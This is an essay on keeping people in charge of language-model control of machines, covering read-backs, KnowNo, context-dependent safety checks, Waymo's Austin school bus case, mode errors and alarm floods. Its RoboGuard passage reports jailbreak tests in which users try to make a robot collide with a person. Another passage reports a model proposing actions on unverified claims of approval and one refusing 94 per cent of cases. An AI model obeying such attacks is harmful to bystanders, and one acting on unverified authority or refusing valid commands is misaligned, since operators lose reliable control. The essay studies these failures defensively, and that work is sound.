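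Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, analysed 51 hours of radio traffic from five US centres that handle aircraft between airports. About 4 per cent of pilots' responses contained a wrong item, such as a substituted digit, and another 67 per cent left something out. Wrong items became more common when a transmission covered two or more topics, such as altitude and heading. Prinzo and colleagues therefore recommended no more than three topics per transmission, with any route sent separately. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) cites research that puts the error rate between one communication in 100 and one in 16.

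A wrong read-back helps only if somebody notices it. Suppose pilots get 4 per cent of instructions wrong and air traffic controllers miss 40 per cent of the wrong read-backs, which is in line with research on American control towers in the 1990s. Then

0.04 × 0.40 = 1.6 per cent

of instructions are still wrong after the check, or about one in 60. Read-back also does nothing about an instruction that was wrong from the start, because the pilot will repeat it faithfully.

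Sending instructions as text avoids mishearing. Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City*, studied ten hours of radio traffic before the centre there was due to introduce text messages. Most read-back errors involved a change of radio frequency, which an air traffic controller can send as text. Nearly 2 per cent of transmissions got blocked or collided with another speaker's, which text also avoids. But a controller can still send the wrong message, and a pilot can misread it. Similarly, an operator who switches from voice to a touch screen avoids speech-recognition errors such as "too" for "two", but can still tap the wrong truck.

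Software can also detect read-back errors. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* describes a system that detected 81 per cent of them in recordings from airspace managed by Isavia, Iceland's air navigation company. *SCOPE* (2026) uses a language model to check read-backs. In one of its examples, a pilot told to turn to heading 330 read back "30" and added a digit to the flight number. A plug-in component accepted the read-back, but the language model flagged it. In another example, the plug-in raised a false alarm about a pilot who had shortened the wording but kept the essential items. Two examples can't establish an error rate, but they show that a useful monitor has to ignore harmless differences as well as catch dangerous ones.

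### What the control AI should read back

A control AI can repeat an instruction correctly and still carry it out wrongly. When GPT-5 was told to reduce a motor's speed by 10, it left out the minus sign and raised the speed by 10 instead. A read-back of "reduce speed by 10" would not have revealed the error, but "Speed is 100, new speed will be 110" would have. The read-back should therefore come from the final values, after the language model and its tools have finished but before the controller receives anything.

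For motion, the equivalent is a preview. The software draws the truck's planned path and stopping point on the operator's screen, or overlays a ghost image of the excavator's bucket on the camera picture, and the machine waits for approval. The operator can spot a wrong destination at a glance, even if they would have struggled to describe the right path in words.

A preview can still mislead the operator if it relies on an outdated picture. If the control AI uses last week's survey both to locate the dump's edge and to display the path, the truck will appear to stop at a safe distance even if the edge has since moved. Drawing the path over live video gives the operator a better chance of noticing the change. A preview also becomes outdated if a person or vehicle enters the path after the operator approves it. A vision-language-action model that computes only the next second or so of motion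 cannot provide a complete path to preview.

### Robots that ask when uncertain

Reading back every command takes time, and most commands may already be clear. A robot could instead ask only when it is uncertain. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this called KnowNo. In the paper's example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

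1. A language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers this multiple-choice question. The probability it assigns to each letter serves as its confidence in that action.
3. The software discards every option with a confidence below a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and the person stops the robot if the right option is missing.

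Language models can be confident and wrong, so the threshold can't simply be a number that sounds safe. Ren and colleagues set it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. They collected 400 example scenarios, marked the right action in each, and calculated

score = 1 − the model's confidence in the right action.

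Suppose the robot should succeed at least 85 per cent of the time. The software ranks the 400 scores from lowest to highest and picks the 341st (401 × 0.85, rounded up). If that score is 0.9, the software keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.1. If the model gave the plastic bowl a confidence of 0.65 and the metal bowl 0.25, the software would keep both, so the robot would ask.

The guarantee holds because, if a new scenario comes from the same source as the other 400, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 341 is 341 ÷ 401, or just over 85 per cent, and in those cases the software keeps the right action among its options. The model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, but with a worse model, the software keeps more options and the robot asks more often.

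This guarantee holds on average over all the sets of 400 examples that Ren and colleagues could have collected. They make the threshold slightly stricter so that they can be 99 per cent sure the guarantee holds for the set they actually have.

Jobs with several steps need a further adjustment. If each of five steps had an independent 85 per cent chance of success, the whole job would succeed only 44 per cent of the time. To make the guarantee cover the whole job, Ren and colleagues score each example job by the step where the model was least confident in the right action.

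In an office kitchen, a robot that always followed the model's best guess chose the right plan 62 per cent of the time. With KnowNo, it chose correctly 87 per cent of the time, close to the target of 85, but it asked for help in 67 per cent of cases, or about 2.7 questions for each extra success. A simpler method without the calibration needed help in 81 per cent of cases to do equally well. In another experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps, and 92 per cent of trials with KnowNo included at least one question.

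These rates are a poor forecast for a mine or factory, because the instructions were deliberately ambiguous and the main language model, PaLM-2L, dates from 2023. A current model with clear commands would probably need to ask much less often. But the method needs access to the model's probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

### What the guarantee leaves out

An 85 per cent success rate is an average over all scenarios. If one command in 200 tells a truck to stop short of soft ground, the truck could get every one of those wrong without noticeably changing the average. The guarantee also counts a wrong action and a halted job as the same kind of failure, although their consequences differ greatly on a large machine.

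New commands must also resemble the examples used for calibration. If a mine's 400 examples were all collected in the dry season, the guarantee does not cover the wet season. Collecting new ones is fairly quick, since Ren and colleagues labelled 400 single-step examples in about an hour and a half, but somebody has to notice that conditions have changed.

The guarantee covers the choice of plan. It assumes that the robot can carry out the plan and that the model has an accurate description of the objects around the robot. The kitchen robot chose the right plan 87 per cent of the time but completed the task only 76 per cent. Ren and colleagues also assume that the person answers correctly, which didn't happen in the Austin case described below.

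### Why words alone can't show that a command is safe

The command "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is hard to misunderstand, but whether the machine is allowed to carry it out can depend on its light curtain, a set of beams that detects when somebody reaches into a dangerous area. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, by Taukoor and colleagues, gives an example of a rule that allows the command when the curtain is clear and forbids it when something blocks a beam.

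A checker that sees only the words receives the same sentence in both cases. If it always gives the same answer to the same sentence, it must be wrong in one of them. Answering at random doesn't help. If the checker allows the command with probability q, it is right with probability q when the curtain is clear and 1 − q when it is blocked. The expected number of correct answers is

q + (1 − q) = 1

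out of two, whatever the value of q. A more capable model would face the same limit, because the deciding fact is missing from its input.

Taukoor and colleagues then tested whether language models use that fact when they have it. They wrote 15 pairs of cases. Each pair had one command and two machine states that called for opposite answers. For example, a heater may switch on when a tank is at 40 degrees but not at 92, and an inlet valve may open when the tank is 50 per cent full but not at 96. A pair counted as correct only if the model answered both cases correctly. These are the numbers of correct pairs out of 15.

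| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three successes without machine state were luck, because the models had given different answers to identical inputs. When Taukoor and colleagues swapped the two states in every pair, the models correctly reversed both answers in 14, 11, 4 and 1 pairs, in the order of the table. Three of the models were therefore clearly responding to the values. Llama refused 94 per cent of cases even when given the machine state.

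Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading. Of the 50 cases in the full test, 33 were unsafe. Given only the commands, Mistral Small refused every case and scored 66 per cent, while Mistral 7B allowed every case and scored 34 per cent, although neither distinguished safe cases from unsafe ones.

The test is small, and its authors wrote the commands, most of the rules and the machine states. No command ran on a real or simulated machine. The models received complete, up-to-date values with clear names, which may not be available in a plant with a faulty sensor. All four models are also small by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do, though none of these limitations affects the proof.

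The test also didn't let a model wait for more information before deciding. When Qwen had the rules but not the machine's state, it gave no usable verdict in 37 of the 50 cases. Some of the saved replies mentioned missing values, and asking for those values would have been the right response.

Some dangerous commands can be recognized from their wording and the rules alone, such as a request for a speed outside the permitted range. Giving Mistral 7B the rules raised its refusals of such commands from 8 to 32 out of 35. A claim of approval is harder to check, because the wording shows only that somebody made the claim. Taukoor and colleagues used a model to translate commands into controller changes and told it to refuse unsafe requests, but it still proposed an action for all ten commands that claimed approval without evidence.

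### Why interlocks should stand behind the model

An ordinary program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right, which was inevitable because the same rules had defined the right answers. Once an engineer has written the rule and the controller can read the sensor, a few lines of code can apply it every time without a language model. The language model is more useful for working out what the operator wants.

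Timing is another reason to keep the interlock. Suppose the light curtain is clear when a language model starts checking a command, and the model takes two seconds to approve it. Somebody walking at 1.5 metres a second covers three metres in that time. A controller that reads the curtain 100 times a second will detect the person almost immediately, and will keep checking after the machine has started, whereas the model approves each command only once.

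Taukoor and colleagues recommend checking each proposed change against all the rules and trusted current values, and keeping independent interlocks in the controller. They note that Hofmann and colleagues' voice-controlled machine has no safety check between the language model and the controller, although its designers said one could be added. An interlock in the controller works whether the command came from a language model, a touch screen or an attacker.

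An interlock can enforce only conditions that an engineer anticipated and a sensor can measure. A rule about a light curtain is easy to write, but a rule to avoid hazardous areas is much harder because what counts as hazardous changes from place to place.

### Validators that see the rules and the machine's surroundings

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which is designed to apply general rules of this kind to robots directed by language models. A separate language model uses the robot's current map to turn the rules into precise constraints, such as a ban on entering a particular area. This model never receives the user's instructions, so they can't make it drop a rule. Conventional software then checks the robot's plan against the constraints and replaces the plan if it breaks one.

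In one trial, a user told a robot to find a person and collide with them. At first there was nobody on the map, and RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot had found somebody, RoboGuard added a constraint that stopped it from driving towards that person, which a fixed list of forbidden places could not have done.

The researchers mainly tested deliberate attacks, in which somebody words a request to get around a language model's safety training. Against the strongest attack prepared in advance, RoboGuard reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded in simulation from 92.3 to 2.3 per cent. When attackers could see how RoboGuard worked internally, 5.2 per cent succeeded. The robot still completed all ten safe tasks in the test, but ten is too few to rule out occasional needless refusals.

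These figures are less informative about an operator who makes honest mistakes. When the researchers asked for the harmful actions directly, the unprotected robot complied only 1.3 per cent of the time. But those requests were openly harmful, and an honest mistake usually looks like a normal command.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard always returns a plan that satisfies its constraints. Its failures therefore come from flawed constraints, for instance when the language model doesn't classify a hammer as a possible weapon. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. If the map wrongly shows firm ground at the dump, RoboGuard will approve a plan to drive there.

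*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test language models that advise plant operators. A model's proposed action has to pass five checks. The record of the action must be complete, the evidence must be valid, and the model must have recognised the relevant danger. The action must also fall within the model's authority and the plant's procedures, and its predicted physical consequences must be acceptable. Failing any one check rules out the action, however well it does on the others.

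This check goes further than most interlocks. A model could correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a reactor and still recommend an action based on a suspect flow reading. It could also propose an action that only a supervisor may order. One test case, involving a distillation column, requires the model to pass the decision to someone with more authority. The plant's profile also sets how far ahead to check the consequences, so a model can't make an action look safe by considering only the next few minutes.

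ADMITBench also counts holding, verifying and escalating as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority. A model can therefore pass by requesting help, unlike GPT-5 mini when it responded to an ambiguous command with a question in the test of typed instructions. But ADMITBench is an offline test and doesn't protect a running plant. So far it has two plant profiles, both from the same project, and Misra and colleagues report no model results.

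### The school bus in Austin

A validator that relies on a person for a crucial fact can fail if that person is wrong. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case in Austin, Texas.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires. The car then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the stop, four of them before the agent answered. There was no crash.

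The control AI had good reason to ask, and the agent's answer was easy to interpret as permission to go. But the question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" doesn't show which one the agent got wrong. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't explain what the agent could see.

All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The Austin case casts doubt on this, as Senator Markey's office (2026) argues. The claim may still hold for dangers that a vehicle can detect by itself, such as a suggested path through a parked lorry. In Austin, the car relied on remote staff for the fact it needed to judge whether moving was safe. Once it accepted their answer, "No", it may have had no reason left to reject the advice.

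One remedy is to require stronger evidence for the answer that lets the vehicle move. If its cameras suggest flashing lights and the agent says there are none, the car could stay put and ask a second agent. Waiting too long behind a school bus delays the car by perhaps a minute, while a wrong "No" could kill a child. Another remedy is to use an independent source, such as the online tracking apps that show where some school buses are. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, pointed out that Waymo could have used these apps to keep its cars away from the buses. The companies could also test their claim by giving vehicles wrong answers on a closed course and counting how many they reject.

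In a separate investigation, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). It is examining whether a software update under a December 2025 recall fixed a defect that could make vehicles pass school buses after slowing or stopping. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The agent's "No" is not evidence that the update failed. Even if the update worked, that would not show that the vehicles can reject wrong answers.

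### What checking costs

An operator who confirms commands won't catch every mistake, so a check saves time on average only if

share of mistakes caught > time per check ÷ (error rate × time lost per mistake).

Suppose a confirmation takes five seconds and a mistake wastes ten minutes. If 4 per cent of commands go wrong, the check saves time overall if the operator catches at least 21 per cent of the mistakes. If only 1 per cent go wrong, the operator has to catch at least 83 per cent. Better language models get fewer commands wrong, so they make routine confirmation harder to justify for mistakes that waste little time.

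If an error would instead stop work for 40 hours, asking the operator to confirm the command saves more time than it takes, even if the operator catches fewer than one in 200 such errors. This is no reason to rely on the operator, though, because a check can save time overall and still miss nearly every error.

Interruptions also take attention away from other machines, and the requests may come all at once, as they did during the San Francisco blackout. Automatic monitors can reduce this burden, but they add false alarms. *Enhancing Air Traffic Control Communication Systems with Integrated Automatic Speech Recognition* reports that speech recognition in air traffic control has an error rate of around 4 per cent, and that correcting mistakes and handling false alarms add to the workload.

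Suppose a monitor catches 81 per cent of wrong read-backs and flags 4 per cent of correct ones (the second figure is an assumption). In 1,000 read-backs with 40 errors, it raises about 32 real alarms and 38 false ones. With only ten errors, it raises about eight real alarms and 40 false ones. When five alarms in six are false, as in the second case, people will probably start to dismiss them without looking.

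Confirmations can become habitual in the same way. A "hear-back error" occurs when a pilot or air traffic controller hears something other than what the other person said. Wings Magazine attributes it largely to habit and says it can affect even very experienced people after they have given or received similar instructions many times. This is a trade magazine's description without measurements, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is. An operator who has approved 200 correct truck destinations in a shift could similarly miss an error in the 201st.

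It may help to ask "North dump or south dump?" instead of "Confirm north dump?", because the operator then has to choose a destination rather than just press "yes". For the most dangerous commands, the operator could enter the destination a second time without seeing the first entry. This takes longer, so it makes sense only for a few commands.

An engineer can test whether operators still read the confirmations by inserting wrong ones during simulator sessions. For example, a truck's read-back might name the south dump after the operator has chosen the north one. The share of operators who object gives the catch rate for the formula above. The wrong read-backs should be rare and appear late in a long session, because an operator who expects a trick will look more carefully than one on an ordinary night shift.

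## Showing the operator what the machine is doing

A read-back shows what the control AI is about to do. Once the machine has acted, the operator also has to find out what it actually did, and can correct only what the interface reveals. Roughly,

share of errors corrected = share the interface reveals × share of those the operator notices × share of those the operator can still correct in time.

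Suppose the operator notices 80 per cent of the errors that appear on the screen and can correct 90 per cent of those in time. If the interface shows every error, the operator corrects 72 per cent of them. If it shows only half, the operator corrects 36 per cent of all errors, and even a perfect operator with instant controls could correct no more than half.

### The lamp at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened as designed. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and coolant escaped. A lamp in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, according to the October 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The operators took the lamp to mean that the valve had closed, and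 the leak continued for more than two hours.

Their mistake about the valve led to a worse one. Emergency pumps had started automatically, but the operators feared the system was filling with water and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that the pumps would have prevented damage to the reactor core, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the flow.

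The lamp was only part of the cause. The commission also criticised the operators' training and the emergency procedures, and found that the operators had ignored other signs of the leak. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off their scales. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, but nobody had told other plants how operators should respond.

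A display should report the state measured by a sensor and show the command separately. For a valve, the interface can show the command sent, the position measured by a switch on the valve, and the flow in the pipe beyond it. If the valve normally closes in five seconds, the software can raise an alarm when the measured position still doesn't match the command after eight. On a haul truck, the display should base "stopped" on the measured wheel speed and show "stop command received" as a separate message.

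Sensors can also be wrong. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from Britain's safety regulator, HSE. An independent measurement can expose such a fault. If the screen shows an open valve but no flow beyond it, the operator knows something is wrong.

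Even an accurate reading can mislead an operator who doesn't know what it means. *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), an investigation report by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), describes how maintenance work changed the way a drum's water level appeared on the screen. Water used to overflow into the drum's naphtha outlet at a reading of 100 per cent, but after the change it overflowed at 69 per cent. The change was unintended, so nobody told the operators, who would have thought they had almost a third of the scale left.

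### The same entry in a different mode

A mode error occurs when the operator does something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. It's a common cause of automation surprise, in which an automated system does something its user did not expect. The interface may still accept the entry, so the error is hard to notice until the machine moves.

The best-known example is probably the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg on the evening of 20 January 1992, which killed 87 of the 96 people on board. The pilots planned to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. One knob on the autopilot's panel set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. The panel displayed the planned angle as "−3.3" and showed rates in hundreds of feet a minute, so "−33" meant 3,300 feet a minute.

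At an assumed ground speed of 140 knots, or about 14,200 feet a minute, the intended descent rate would have been

14,200 × tan(3.3°) = about 820 feet a minute.

The aircraft instead descended at about 3,300 feet a minute, four times the intended rate, so every ten seconds it lost about 410 feet more than it should have. Showing which of the two modes is selected takes only one bit of information, but the crew can't interpret the digits without it.

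The French commission of inquiry could not determine with certainty why the descent was so steep, although popular accounts often present the mode error as an established fact. The commission thought it fairly probable that the crew had confused the modes or selected the wrong value, and very unlikely that the panel had failed. Whatever the cause, the crew did not notice the high descent rate, the lowered nose or the increasing speed. They were busy because a late change of approach meant they had to line up the aircraft, configure it for landing and start the descent almost at once.

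Airbus later changed the panel to show the descent rate with all four digits, so that "−3300" no longer looked like "−3.3". The inquiry never proved the mode error, but the change was sensible because the display was ambiguous and easy to fix.

### Manual and automatic modes on a robot

Industrial robots have a similar problem, because a speed setting of "100 per cent" can mean different speeds in different modes. A technician teaches a robot its movements in manual mode, where the international standard ISO 10218 limits reduced-speed operation to 250 millimetres a second. In automatic mode, the same robot might move at 2,000 millimetres a second. During half a second of reaction time, the arm moves 12.5 centimetres in manual mode but a metre in automatic.

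A robot can also surprise somebody when nobody has made a wrong entry. For example, it may be standing still in automatic mode because it is waiting for a part. A technician who thinks it has finished reaches in to clear a jam, a sensor detects the part, and the arm moves. A stopped arm and a waiting arm look the same, much as stopped and waiting haul trucks did to the two people who tried to board them after the wireless trailer failed.

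Several design choices make these errors less likely:

- The interface shows the mode and the unit beside the value, for instance "automatic, 2,000 mm/s" instead of "100%".
- A key selects the mode, and a light on the robot shows it to people who can't see the screen.
- In manual mode, the robot moves only while the technician holds down an enabling switch. Letting go stops it, so nobody has to remember to leave the mode.
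- Changing the mode never starts a movement. The operator has to give a separate start command, and the software discards any speed entered in the previous mode.
- An interlock stops the robot in automatic mode when somebody opens the gate in its fence.

The interlock gives the strongest protection because it works even if the technician has misread everything else. The labels are still useful because an interlock protects only the people it was designed for, and a robot in the wrong mode can still wreck a product or a tool. Removing a mode is better than labelling it, if the work allows. If an autopilot accepted only angles, pilots could not confuse an angle with a rate, but they sometimes need to set a rate.

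Control by language can introduce modes that no designer has named. If an operator says "raise it by ten", the meaning of "it" depends on the previous sentence. An operator who returns from a break, or takes over from a colleague, may not know which setting the control AI would change. The interface can remove the ambiguity by always showing that setting.

### Alarm floods

An interface can also hide the machine's state by reporting too much. In a plant, one fault can set off alarms on every pump, tank and pipe downstream. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The computer that printed the alarms fell more than an hour behind events. A shift supervisor testified that even before the accident, the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

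In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. EEMUA 191, a widely used guide from a British association of industrial equipment users, recommends no more than one alarm every ten minutes on average in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. ISA-18.2, a widely used American standard from the International Society of Automation, recommends that a system spend less than about 1 per cent of its time in flood.

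According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), an alarm flood is usually defined as starting when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* says people can possibly respond to even ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple.

A rough calculation gives a similar limit. In studies of people supervising several machines, performance fell when they were busy 70 per cent of the time. An operator who takes 30 seconds to read an alarm, find the cause and respond reaches that workload at 14 alarms every ten minutes. If each alarm takes a minute, the limit is seven.

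### The refineries at Milford Haven and Toledo

At Milford Haven, a lightning storm upset the refinery in the morning, and staff tried for hours to keep a unit running that they should have shut down. The official investigation found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That left

11 × 60 ÷ 275 = 2.4 seconds

for each alarm, or 4.8 seconds if the two operators divided them perfectly. Priorities gave them little help, because 87 per cent of the refinery's alarms had high priority. EEMUA 191 recommends about 5 per cent, with 15 per cent medium and 80 per cent low, according to a magazine from ABB, which sells control systems. HSE also noted that the screens gave no overview of the process.

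Investigators from the US Chemical Safety Board counted 3,712 alarms at one console in the 12 hours before a fire killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022. The refinery had process upsets throughout the day. In the evening, liquid naphtha, a flammable petroleum product, overflowed into a drum meant for fuel gas. Staff released naphtha from the drum onto the ground, and the vapour ignited.

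| Period | Alarms | Average time for each |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA 191 limit in steady operation, 10 minutes | 1 | 600 seconds |
| Usual threshold for a flood, 10 minutes | 10 | 60 seconds |
| Toledo, last 12 hours | 3,712 | 11.6 seconds |
| Toledo, 5:30 to 6:45 p.m. | 765 | 5.9 seconds |
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | 275 | 2.4 seconds |
| Toledo, busiest 10 minutes of the evening | 281 | 2.1 seconds |

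EEMUA 191 describes more than 100 alarms in the ten minutes after an upset as "definitely excessive" and very likely to make operators give up on the alarm system. Both refineries exceeded that figure. At 30 seconds an alarm, the 281 alarms in Toledo's busiest ten minutes would have taken one person more than two hours to handle, so keeping up would have required 14 people. The console normally had one operator, though more than one person worked there that evening.

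At 6:10 p.m., for example, a high-priority alarm warned that the fuel gas drum was filling with liquid. Seven minutes passed before an operator radioed the workers outside, after another alarm showed that the level had risen further. The console received 55 alarms in that time. One operator told the CSB that by then "almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in".

The most frequent alarm that evening was for high flow from another unit into the drum, which might have helped the operators find the source of the liquid. It went off 22 times in one minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and the valve feeding naphtha to that unit stayed open until 7:04 p.m., nearly 20 minutes after the fire began.

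The CSB concluded that the flood of alarms contributed to the accident by overwhelming and distracting the operators. Fewer alarms might not have been enough to prevent it, though. The same drum had overfilled with naphtha in 2019, and the company had not added any engineering controls to prevent a recurrence, such as an automatic shut-off, which would have worked without anyone reading an alarm.

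### Cutting the number of alarms

Some of the remedies are simple. A deadband stops an alarm from clearing until the reading has moved well away from the limit, so a level hovering around an 80 per cent limit doesn't set it off repeatedly. A delay prevents an alarm when a reading crosses the limit for only a second or two. The software can also suppress alarms that are irrelevant in the machine's current state, such as low flow from a pump that somebody has deliberately switched off.

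Removing repeats would have greatly reduced the number of alarms at Toledo, but not enough to end the flood. Between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m., six repeating alarms made up 47 per cent of the 765 that sounded. If each of the six had sounded once, about 410 would have remained, or one every 11 seconds. Grouping all the repeats would have left 203 different alarms, or 27 every ten minutes, which is still well above the threshold for a flood. To get below it, the software would also have had to recognise which alarms had a common cause.

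Operators can temporarily silence an alarm, which engineers call shelving. At Toledo, an operator shelved two high-level alarms on a tower that was filling with naphtha. This reduced the noise but also removed the tower's level from the list of active alarms the operators were watching. A shelved alarm is safer if it returns as soon as the level rises further, rather than only when a timer runs out.

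Monthly averages can hide an alarm flood. The ISA's target of 1 per cent allows 7.2 hours of flood in a 30-day month, so a plant can meet it even if one operator is overwhelmed for most of a shift. In January 2022, the Toledo console was in flood 0.18 per cent of the time and averaged about five alarms an hour. On the day of the fire, it averaged about 255 an hour. That day alone would have put the console over the monthly target, but the monthly figure would have shown this only after the fire.

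The CSB therefore asked the ISA to set targets for individual alarm floods, including their length and peak rate. According to a later CSB summary, the refinery has since started checking its flood figures daily and reviewing every ten-minute period in which a console receives more than a set number of alarms.

### AI aids that diagnose the upset

Software that can find the common cause of 200 alarms would be very useful during an alarm flood. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, described below, and several other recent papers study whether language models or other AI can help people make sense of technical systems. Such software can influence the machine without controlling it, because the operator acts on what it reports.

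*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) tested an AI decision aid in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 47 participants. Everyone's screen showed production graphs, procedures and a list of alarms. One group also had a box in which the AI identified the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm went off and summarised what to do. Participants who agreed with the suggestion had to acknowledge it and then follow the steps.

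In tests in a simulated control room, a similar aid could improve performance and reduce mental workload. But operators could also become less aware of the situation as they came to depend on its guidance. This is a serious drawback because an operator who has lost track of the plant is less able to notice when the aid is wrong.

Better numerical evidence comes from outside control rooms. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had people answer questions from the LSAT, a reasoning test for American law schools, with help from a model that was right 60 per cent of the time. When people saw only the model's answers, they got 48.5 per cent right, worse than if they had always followed the model. When a language model also explained the answers, they got 72.5 per cent right and were better at both accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones.

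The results fit a simple formula:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r.

Here p is how often the AI is right, a is how often people agree with it when it is right, and r is how often they reach the right answer when it is wrong. For people who saw only the answers, this gives 0.6 × 62.5 + 0.4 × 27.5 = 48.5 per cent.

By contrast, *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that analysis written by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy or reliance on AI when they predicted incomes or whether offenders would commit more crimes. The results probably differ partly because a reader can check an argument about a logic question step by step but can't check a prediction about a stranger that way. If so, an explanation of a plant upset should help most when it points to readings the operator can check.

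### When operators trust the aid too much

Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it independently, can lead people to act on a wrong suggestion or miss a fault because the software raised no alarm. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), which summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, notes that people are especially likely to skip the check under a heavy mental load. An operator is therefore least likely to question the advice during an alarm flood, when they need it most. The paper adds that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible, whether or not it is right.

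People can even follow advice that contains no information. Murray's *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI* describes an experiment at the University of California, Merced, in which about two-thirds of participants let a robot change their minds in simulated life-or-death decisions. The researchers had told them that the robot could be wrong, and its advice was random. The participants weren't trained operators, so the figure is a poor estimate for a control room, but a warning that the AI makes mistakes is a weak safeguard.

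Experience may not protect operators either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation, but it also cites a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss problems that the automation hadn't reported.

The formula above shows how an aid can help on average and still do harm in an unusual emergency. Suppose operators find the right cause 70 per cent of the time by themselves. With the aid, they agree with 95 per cent of its correct diagnoses and find the right cause in 30 per cent of the cases where it is wrong. If the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, they succeed in

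0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 30 = 88.5 per cent

of cases. In a kind of upset that the aid has never encountered, it might be right only half the time. The operators' success rate would then fall to 62.5 per cent, below what they would achieve alone if such upsets were no harder for them than others.

### Measuring whether the trust is justified

How often operators accept advice is a poor measure of whether they were right to accept it. Suppose an aid makes 100 suggestions, of which 90 are right, and an operator accepts 80 of the right ones and all ten wrong ones. The acceptance rate of 90 per cent matches the aid's accuracy, but the operator has caught none of its mistakes. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a language-model chat aid with a dashboard for industrial tasks, lists several definitions of excessive reliance. One is accepting a larger share of the wrong suggestions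 than of the right ones. This operator meets that definition, having accepted 100 per cent of the wrong suggestions and 89 per cent of the right ones.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who watch for cyberattacks on drones, records each person's decision before and after they see the AI's explanation. This method is more informative because it shows whether a person who switched to the AI's answer corrected a mistake or made one. A control-room simulator could do the same by asking operators for their own diagnosis before showing them the aid's diagnosis. In a real emergency, the operator may not have time for this.

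Operators' ratings can hide an assistant's errors. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), a plan for a control room at the physics laboratory CERN, proposes that operators mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect. An operator who trusts the assistant too much will mark some wrong suggestions as correct, so somebody should rate them again once the real cause of the problem is known. The plan also counts manual interventions per shift to measure workload. Fewer interventions could mean that the assistant is saving work, or that operators have stopped noticing when they need to step in.

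The rule about measured states also applies to these aids. A diagnosis is an inference, so the interface should label it as one and show the measurements behind it. For example, an aid at Toledo could have suggested that naphtha was entering the fuel gas drum from the neighbouring unit, and shown the high flow reading and the measured position of the valve that fed that unit. An operator could have checked the valve in a few seconds, but would have had to treat the flow reading with more caution, because the meter normally measured gas and was now measuring liquid.

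## Planning handovers and loss of the link

An operator who sees a machine going wrong may have to take control of it from the control AI or from a colleague at another station. The operator taking over needs authority over the machine, knowledge of its current settings, an understanding of the situation, and enough time to act.

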